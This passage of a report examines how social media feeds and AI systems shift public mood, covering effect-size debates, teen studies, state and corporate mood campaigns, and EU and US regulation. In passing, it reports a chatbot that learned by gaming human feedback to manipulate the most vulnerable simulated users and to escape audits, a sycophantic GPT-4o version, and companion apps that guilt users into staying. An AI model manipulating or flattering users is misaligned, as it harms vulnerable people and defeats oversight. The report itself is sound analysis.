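Allcott and colleagues found that people who started out unhappier than the median did not benefit significantly more or less than happier people from leaving Facebook or Instagram. But a comparison of two halves is weak evidence about the most distressed 5%.

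In principle, an experiment could detect uneven effects by comparing the spread of scores in the treated and control groups. If a random 2% of the treated group moved by a full standard deviation (SD), that group's SD would increase by about 1%. If scores are normally distributed, reliably detecting that increase would take more than 80,000 people in each group, about twice as many as detecting the average shift of 0.02 SD. Facebook's 2012 experiment was large enough, but it measured only the words people posted.

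### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists disagree about how much effects of this size matter. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that small effects can have large consequences when they recur. They measure effects by the correlation *r*, which is about half of *d* when the effect is small and researchers compare two groups of equal size, so the effect of leaving Facebook would be an *r* of about 0.03.

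Funder and Ozer's main example is baseball. A player's batting skill has a correlation of only 0.056 with whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat. But a typical player bats about 550 times a season, and over that many turns the difference between good and bad hitters can decide whether a team reaches the playoffs. Funder and Ozer apply the same reasoning to social life. A new college student who has 20 conversations a day has 550 within a month, so even a slight advantage in each could make her noticeably more popular.

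*Small Effects* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2021) starts from genetics, where complex traits usually have many causes, each with a small effect, and argues that the same is probably true in psychology. Journals that demand large effects therefore encourage researchers to exaggerate and to overlook real causes. The paper also argues that small effects can matter because they accumulate over time or reach many people.

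In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues replied that researchers have to show that an effect accumulates. An effect may grow through repetition or by spreading to other people, but people can also get used to a stimulus, resist it or return to their usual state. Anvari and colleagues found that 31 of 48 papers citing Götz and colleagues used the citation to defend the importance of an effect, and none considered arguments against its importance. In another reply, Primbs and colleagues (2022) warned that the accumulation argument could be used to justify any small effect.

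The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Funder and Ozer say that repeated effects can level off or even reverse, and that psychological theories should specify when effects accumulate. They also warn that small effects are more likely than large ones to come entirely from a flaw in the study, such as the influence of experimenters' expectations.

A feed's daily effects on mood may not add up the way a player's hits do, because today's irritation may be gone tomorrow. Suppose a feed lowers mood by 0.02 SD every day, and a fraction *k* of the accumulated shift remains the next day. The total shift then approaches 0.02/(1 − *k*) SD, which is 0.02 SD if nothing remains, 0.04 SD if half remains and 0.2 SD if nine tenths remains. If all of it remained, mood would fall by 7.3 SD in a year, leaving the average user in a worse mood than almost anyone alive today.

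If daily effects are anywhere near this large, they must therefore fade somewhat, but researchers don't know how much. The experiment on X changed anger in the feed without detectably changing the emotions people reported after the week. Anxiety in Britain also fell substantially within weeks of its peak in March 2020. These results suggest that *k* is well below 1 for everyday emotions. But the larger effects among students who had longer access to Facebook suggest some accumulation.

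Even an effect that doesn't accumulate can matter if the outcome is serious enough. Funder and Ozer cite research on aspirin in which a correlation of 0.03 corresponded to 85 fewer heart attacks among nearly 11,000 people. The correlation for leaving Facebook is the same, but a prevented heart attack matters far more than a slightly better answer on a mood survey.

### How much people differ

Several studies of teenagers have tried to find out whether social media's small average effects conceal large effects on some individuals.

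For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 teenagers about their mood six times a day for a week. After scrolling through social media without posting or chatting, 46% felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt about the same.

Those percentages are less precise than they look, because each teenager gave an average of only about 35 answers. Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (*Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, 2025) analyzed the same data and found only one teenager whose individual result was clearly larger than a negligible change. When they estimated the distribution for all teenagers instead of classifying the 63 individuals, their estimate of the share who felt worse rose from 10% to 23%, with a plausible range of 8% to 39%.

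*Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) describes a larger study that followed 387 teenagers for three weeks, with up to 126 surveys each. The average effect of browsing on well-being was zero, but the estimates for individuals ranged from −0.30 to +0.35, measured in SDs of well-being for each SD of browsing. Effects of at least 0.05 in size were negative for about 20% of the teenagers and positive for about another 20%. However, few of the individual effects were statistically significant (5% on the negative side and 3% on the positive), and chance alone would produce some significant effects.

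Teenagers who feel envy while browsing may be more vulnerable. In the study, browsing had a negative effect on 25% of those who felt envy, compared with 13% of those who didn't.

A third study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2026), found far more harm. It used 44,211 daily diaries from 479 teenagers over 100 days and reported that social media had consistently negative effects on 60% of them across well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. Another 13.6% experienced both benefits and harms. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp, which people use mainly for messaging, had positive effects or none.

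The share of teenagers who seem to be harmed ranges from 10% to 60% in studies by members of the same research group. The studies covered different outcomes and periods, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but neither is a reliable estimate for teenagers in general.

Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) also question the approach itself. In *How should we investigate variation*, they point out that people differ in almost every psychological response, so finding differences is not very informative. They want researchers to test whether the differences are large enough to matter and what explains them. Valkenburg and colleagues reply that their statistical model separates real differences from noise and that they chose in advance the smallest effect worth counting.

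That reply doesn't address cause and effect, since none of these studies randomly assigned teenagers to use social media. If a teenager scrolls when bored or upset, scrolling can look harmful to that person in the data even if it has no effect. Teenagers probably do respond differently from one another, but these studies can't establish how many are seriously harmed.

### What a system aimed at mood could add

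None of the feeds in the table was designed to make people as happy or as miserable as possible. A system designed to do that might have larger effects, and digital tools designed to improve mood usually have larger effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a trial of distressed women in which an AI therapy app improved symptoms of depression and anxiety by 0.29 SD after six months. In another they cite, access to the meditation app Headspace improved similar symptoms by 0.46 SD after four weeks.

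These figures are several times the effect of leaving Facebook, but they come from people who agreed to try a product meant to help them. Someone who opens a feed to see friends' photos hasn't agreed to such a program and may ignore or resist it. No comparable figures exist for systems designed to make people feel worse for months, because an ethics board would not approve the trial.

A system aimed at mood could change more of what people see. Experiments have shown that removing or adding hostile posts changes how angry people feel while using the feed. These experiments have not compared several doses over months, so the idea that twice the exposure has twice the effect is a guess. Allcott and colleagues found that heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light users from leaving Facebook or Instagram, which does not support a simple relationship between time spent and harm.

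An optimizing system could also choose different posts for each person. Suppose a certain kind of post makes half of users feel 0.1 SD worse and the other half 0.1 SD better. Showing it to everyone leaves the average unchanged, while showing it only to the half it makes feel worse lowers the average by 0.05 SD. An experiment that finds no average effect from showing a post to everyone therefore doesn't rule out an average effect from targeting it.

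Researchers have shown that feeds can be tailored to individuals, but they haven't measured how much this increases a feed's effect on mood. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds that rank posts from a person's own timeline by that person's values. In one experiment, 141 participants compared a feed of this kind with one in Twitter's engagement-based order and chose the one with more content reflecting a given value. Their choices don't show how the feeds made them feel. The chatbot that learned to manipulate the most vulnerable 2% of its users was interacting with simulated people.

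A platform would also have to learn how each person responds. Valkenburg and colleagues report that with fewer than 50 answers from a teenager, they could detect only effects of about 0.20 or more. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many answers. Few people would answer hundreds of mood surveys, but a platform could make rougher guesses by grouping similar users or inferring their moods from their behavior.

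Running such a system for years might increase its effect or give people time to adapt. The longest feed experiment lasted several months and found no change in well-being. But deliberate treatment can have lasting effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a follow-up of two psychotherapy trials in India, which found that depression was still 0.15 SD lower four to five years later. Those patients learned skills they could keep using, so the result may not apply to a feed.

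Changing the feed for everyone at once would add spillover, because people's responses also affect their friends. Estimates for the use of emotional words imply that this spillover multiplies the direct effect by between 1.06 and 2.5. Researchers have no equivalent estimate for feelings across a whole platform.

Nobody has measured whether a stronger dose or tailoring would double the effect on mood, so multiplying these possibilities together gives no more reason to expect a large total than a small one. Starting from 0.06 SD, doubling the effect for a stronger dose, doubling it again for tailoring and multiplying by 1.5 for spillover gives 0.36 SD, about as large as the rise in distress among young Americans. If people adapted to half of that effect, 0.18 SD would remain. If dose and tailoring added nothing and the spillover multiplier were 1.1, the total would be 0.07 SD.

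## Deliberate attempts to steer public mood and the rules against them

Governments and companies have sometimes tried to change people's moods or profit from them. The known cases provide plenty of evidence of what they tried but almost none of how people felt afterward. Lawmakers have mostly responded to severe harm, so their rules are better suited to helping a teenager in crisis than to addressing a slight drop in mood across a whole population.

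### Cheerful posts by Chinese officials

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published emails leaked from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in southern China. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted from these emails 43,757 social media posts that government workers had written as if they were ordinary citizens. People in China call such writers the "50-cent party", after a rumor about what they earn per post. The researchers found no sign of these payments, and almost all the writers already had government jobs.

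None of the leaked posts in a random sample of 200 argued with the government's critics, though journalists and academics had assumed that these writers did. About 80% of the leaked posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and expressions of gratitude. The share was 51% in a larger set of posts from the writers' Weibo accounts.

The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 appeared around the Qingming festival, when people honor the dead and the authorities worry about protests. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district produced about 1,100 posts, many about subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people from events that could bring crowds onto the streets. They estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide.

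The researchers studied what officials wrote and when, not how readers reacted, so the effect on the public's mood is unknown. Many of the posts probably had few readers. More than half of the posts whose location was recorded in the emails were on government websites, and many of the Weibo accounts devoted to this work had ten followers or fewer. The researchers estimate that about one in 178 posts on commercial sites was fabricated. At that rate, someone who read 158 posts a day, as participants in the experiment on X did, would see about one fabricated post a day, though more during a burst.

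Distraction can also succeed without improving anyone's mood, if it gets people to talk about national heroes instead of a riot. Fabricated cheerful posts raise the sentiment measured on Chinese social media, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to estimate the country's mood, as Wang and colleagues did for the start of the pandemic.

### Facebook's Australian document

On May 1, 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a document that Facebook had shared with an advertiser. According to The Conversation, the document described an analysis of 6.4 million young people in high school, university and work. It claimed that Facebook could tell when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "useless" or like a "failure". It also said that they looked ahead early in the week and reflected at the weekend.

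In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook replied that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state." It said the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. But it admitted that the research had bypassed its review process, which it had strengthened after the dispute over the 2012 experiment.

Both the newspaper's report and Facebook's denial could be accurate. An advertiser who knows that teenagers tend to feel bad about their bodies on a certain day can buy ads for that day without identifying anyone. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, made a stronger allegation to a US Senate subcommittee in 2025. She said the company could detect when a teenage girl deleted a selfie, so that advertisers could show her ads for beauty products. Meta disputed her account.

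No published evidence shows that such advertising sold more products or made teenagers feel worse. The claim that Facebook could detect these emotions is also doubtful if the company relied on the words people posted, which are a poor guide to how individuals feel. An advertiser may profit from reaching an insecure teenager at the right moment even if her mood doesn't change.

### Influence campaigns that use AI

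Chatbot companies can see the plans of some influence campaigns because the organizers type them into the chatbot. In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts behind operations it linked to countries including China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines. The Philippine operation, which OpenAI traced to a marketing company, used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short political comments for TikTok and Facebook. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told NPR that using AI had not generally brought these operations more engagement.

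In February 2026, OpenAI described a more direct attempt to use emotion. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, partly by stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags attacking Takaichi and complaining about tariffs later appeared online, so the user may have gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI could see the request and some of the posts, but could not tell from them whether anyone in Japan became angrier.

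These reports cover only campaigns that a company caught, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to catch. OpenAI also has a reason to emphasize that its product made little difference. Still, the cases it has published are better evidence that people tried to influence the public than that they succeeded.

### Reach, competition and feedback

A campaign meant to change a country's mood has to reach much of the country. If it reaches 5% of people and worsens their mood by 0.1 SD, the national average falls by only 0.005 SD, assuming no spillover to everyone else. It also has to compete with everything else people see that day, including messages from rivals seeking the opposite effect.

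The organizers then have to find out whether the campaign worked. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.005 SD would take more than 600,000 people in each of two groups. Views and likes are easier to count, but they measure attention rather than mood. In Zhanggong, workers sent in copies of their posts to prove they had completed their assignments, which rewarded them for writing whether or not the posts affected readers.

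AI makes writing far cheaper. If fabricated posts average 50 words and a language model costs $2 per million words, writing 448 million posts would cost about $45,000. AI can also translate posts and word each one differently, which makes fake accounts harder to recognize and may extend their reach.

AI makes text easier to produce, but it doesn't give people more time to read, and rivals can use the same tools. AI is also of limited help in measuring public mood. A language model can sort a million replies by emotion, but that measures only what people chose to express.

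A company that runs a popular feed or chatbot has much less trouble with this. It already has the audience, controls what competes for space on the screen, and can run randomized tests on millions of people. Platform owners, and governments that can give them orders, are therefore much better placed to steer mood than outsiders with fake accounts.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but a system does not violate it merely by affecting people's emotions. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

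A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it too applies only when the harm is significant. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can break these rules if its system has the effect of distorting people's behavior, even if the company didn't intend it. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines apply this to systems that learn to manipulate people by gaming human feedback, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with simulated users.

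The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives wider duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including those from the design of their ranking algorithms, and Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against those risks. The DSA also bans advertising to minors based on profiles of their personal data. A platform in the EU that used teenagers' inferred insecurities to choose their advertisements would now break that rule even if nobody could show harm.

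Article 40 lets researchers study a platform's public data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to investigate systemic risks. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

A company can carry out a risk assessment without learning much about the risk. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment of "concentrated content", the company's term for repeated videos on one theme that may harm people even though each video follows the rules. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, citing figures on videos it had removed for breaking its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures don't measure how often people see permitted videos on the same theme, such as five about sadness. TikTok also didn't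 publish how much repetition its system allows.

### American laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, followed on January 1, 2026, and requires similar crisis procedures. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

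Ordinary users would rarely see the three-hour reminders, since even the heaviest user in OpenAI and MIT's trial averaged under half an hour a day. The reminders could reach people in the very long conversations that Moore and colleagues studied, but some of those users believed the chatbot was conscious, and a notice that it wasn't human might not have changed their minds. Neither state's law restricts flattery of adults, so both would have allowed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

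A Washington State law due to take effect on January 1, 2027, covers tactics closer to those studied in experiments. It restricts the use on minors of techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, including expressions of guilt or loneliness when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found such messages on five of the six companion apps they tested.

### Decisions on addictive design in 2026

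On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that New Mexico had won its own case against Meta the day before. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict concerns harm to one person and does not estimate how the platforms affect people in general.

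The largest case ended in a settlement on August 26, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to most American states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the company's deal with 29 of the states the same day. Florida refused to join. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

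The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main changes for users under 18:

| Change to Facebook and Instagram | Related evidence |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day by default, or one hour if other platforms accept similar terms | People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, extended to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms agree | None of the experiments above tested a nighttime block |
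| No public counts of likes or reactions | Facebook's arrival at colleges seems to have harmed students mainly through social comparison |
| An optional feed that is not personalized | Twitter's latest tweets angered readers less than its ranked ones, but no one has shown a lasting effect on mood |

It makes sense for the stricter limit to depend on other platforms, because a teenager locked out of Instagram could otherwise move to TikTok. Only a parent can lift the time limits, but teenagers have to choose the non-personalized feed themselves, so many may never use it.

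The European Commission has concentrated on TikTok. In February 2026, it issued a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll broke the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the finding "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached its reported 2025 sales target of $186 billion.

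The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a further finding on November 6, concerning repeated videos about sadness, isolation and body image. It is the enforcement action most closely related to mood. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), it was the fifth such finding in the TikTok case, and the company had not yet faced far-reaching consequences.

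### Harm too thin for most of the rules

A feed could make millions of people slightly unhappier without harming any one of them enough to break a law. An example would be a feed that worsened everyone's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, as much as mood improved after people left Facebook.

| Rule | What someone has to show | Would it cover this feed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, a distorted decision and significant harm | Probably not |
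| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | A foreseeable risk to public health or minors, or serious consequences for a person's well-being | Arguably |
| California's companion chatbot law | A breach of a specific duty and an injury | No, because it covers only chatbots |
| An American injury lawsuit | That the product harmed this plaintiff | Very unlikely |

Even seriously distressed people would have trouble proving in court that the feed caused their distress. In the earlier example, a shift of this size raises the share of adults with serious distress from 5% to 5.65%, so the feed would be responsible for about one in nine cases. Courts usually ask whether a product more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury. On these figures alone, the answer would be no for every plaintiff, including those who would not be seriously distressed without the feed. A plaintiff would need evidence from her own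 history, as the Los Angeles jury heard.

The AI Act is less clear, because Article 5 includes significant harm to a group. A regulator could argue that a small harm to each of 100 million people adds up to a significant harm to the group. The Commission's guidelines support this argument a little by treating the scale of a harm as relevant. But the regulator would still have to identify a decision that the feed had distorted, and showing that it had slightly worsened people's moods would not be enough.

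The EU's Digital Services Act fits population-wide mood shifts best. It covers effects on an individual's well-being only if they are serious, but effects on public health need only be negative, so a small change in the mood of a whole population could qualify. The platform would then have to assess and reduce the risk, a much milder requirement than a ban.

### Advertising, art and politics

Lowering the threshold for a ban would create a different problem, because many ordinary activities change people's moods by more than 0.06 SD. A sad film does so for two hours, and charities show hungry children to evoke pity and raise money. Politicians try to make voters angry or hopeful. A law against any deliberate change in mood would cover all of them and give officials great power over speech. The AI Act's preamble therefore states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful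 advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

In the United States, a low threshold could also violate the constitutional right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as expression when they follow the platform's own content standards. It left open whether the same applies to algorithms that respond only to what users do. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects to the Los Angeles verdict on similar grounds. It argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around Section 230, the law that usually protects platforms from liability for what users post, by relabeling editorial decisions about those posts as product defects. It also argues that the verdicts rest on disputed science.

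The scientific objection is strong against claims about average harm but weaker against a claim about one person, who may be unusually vulnerable.

Films and feeds differ in real ways, but the differences don't provide a clear legal distinction. People choose a sad film expecting to be sad, and everyone in the cinema sees the same one, so critics can discuss it. A feed can affect each user differently without anyone knowing, and the company can keep adjusting it until its metrics rise. But people don't choose most advertisements either, and advertisers also test and personalize them.

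The threshold should instead depend on what the law demands. Bans and damages should require serious harm, because imposing them by mistake would suppress legitimate speech. A duty to measure effects and publish the results can apply to much smaller harms, since it places little burden on a company that turns out to be harmless.

### Detection from outside

Auditors can create test accounts, give them a simulated interest and record what a feed shows them. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two Amnesty International studies that documented how TikTok's feed can lead children who watch mental health videos toward depressive and suicidal material. In the 2023 study, after five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts with a simulated interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly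 ten times as many as were shown to accounts without that interest.

Test accounts can show that a feed is capable of this, but not how many real users experience it or how they feel. Browser extensions can record real people's feeds, though they usually miss what people see in phone apps. Both methods are better at finding a conspicuous stream of grim videos than a feed that has become 2% gloomier for everyone, because to detect the smaller change auditors would need a record of the earlier feed or an unaltered one for comparison.

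Chatbots are harder to audit because each conversation is different. If a chatbot manipulated only vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' model did, auditors who posed as ordinary users would miss it. They would have to play many kinds of vulnerable people over long conversations, and could still fail to give a cue that the chatbot had learned to recognize.

### Disclosure of companies' own experiments

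The EU's rules on researchers' access to internal data list A/B test results among the data researchers may request. Meta's settlement with the states provides for an independent auditor who has broad access to the company's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

What outsiders can learn after the fact depends on what a company recorded and what it will release. A company can stop a study early, as the school districts say Meta did with Project Mercury, or have its lawyers claim that documents are confidential. Law360 reported that the judge at the settlement hearing raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege. If companies had to register large experiments in advance, outsiders would know to expect results, and unwelcome ones would be harder to hide.

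Most tests measure clicks and time spent, so publishing them all would still leave the effect on mood unknown. Regulators could require platforms to include a mood survey in major tests and to keep a random 1% of users on an unchanged feed for a year. On a platform with a billion users, that would be 10 million people. If 1% of them answered the survey, comparing their 100,000 answers with those of a much larger group on the ordinary feed could reliably reveal a difference in mood of about 0.01 standard deviations.

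Such a test would still miss spillover between the groups, and the people who answered might not be typical. It would also miss campaigns by outsiders, because their posts could appear in both feeds. A company could hide deliberate mood steering by leaving the experiment off the register, so someone independent would have to compare the register with the company's own records.
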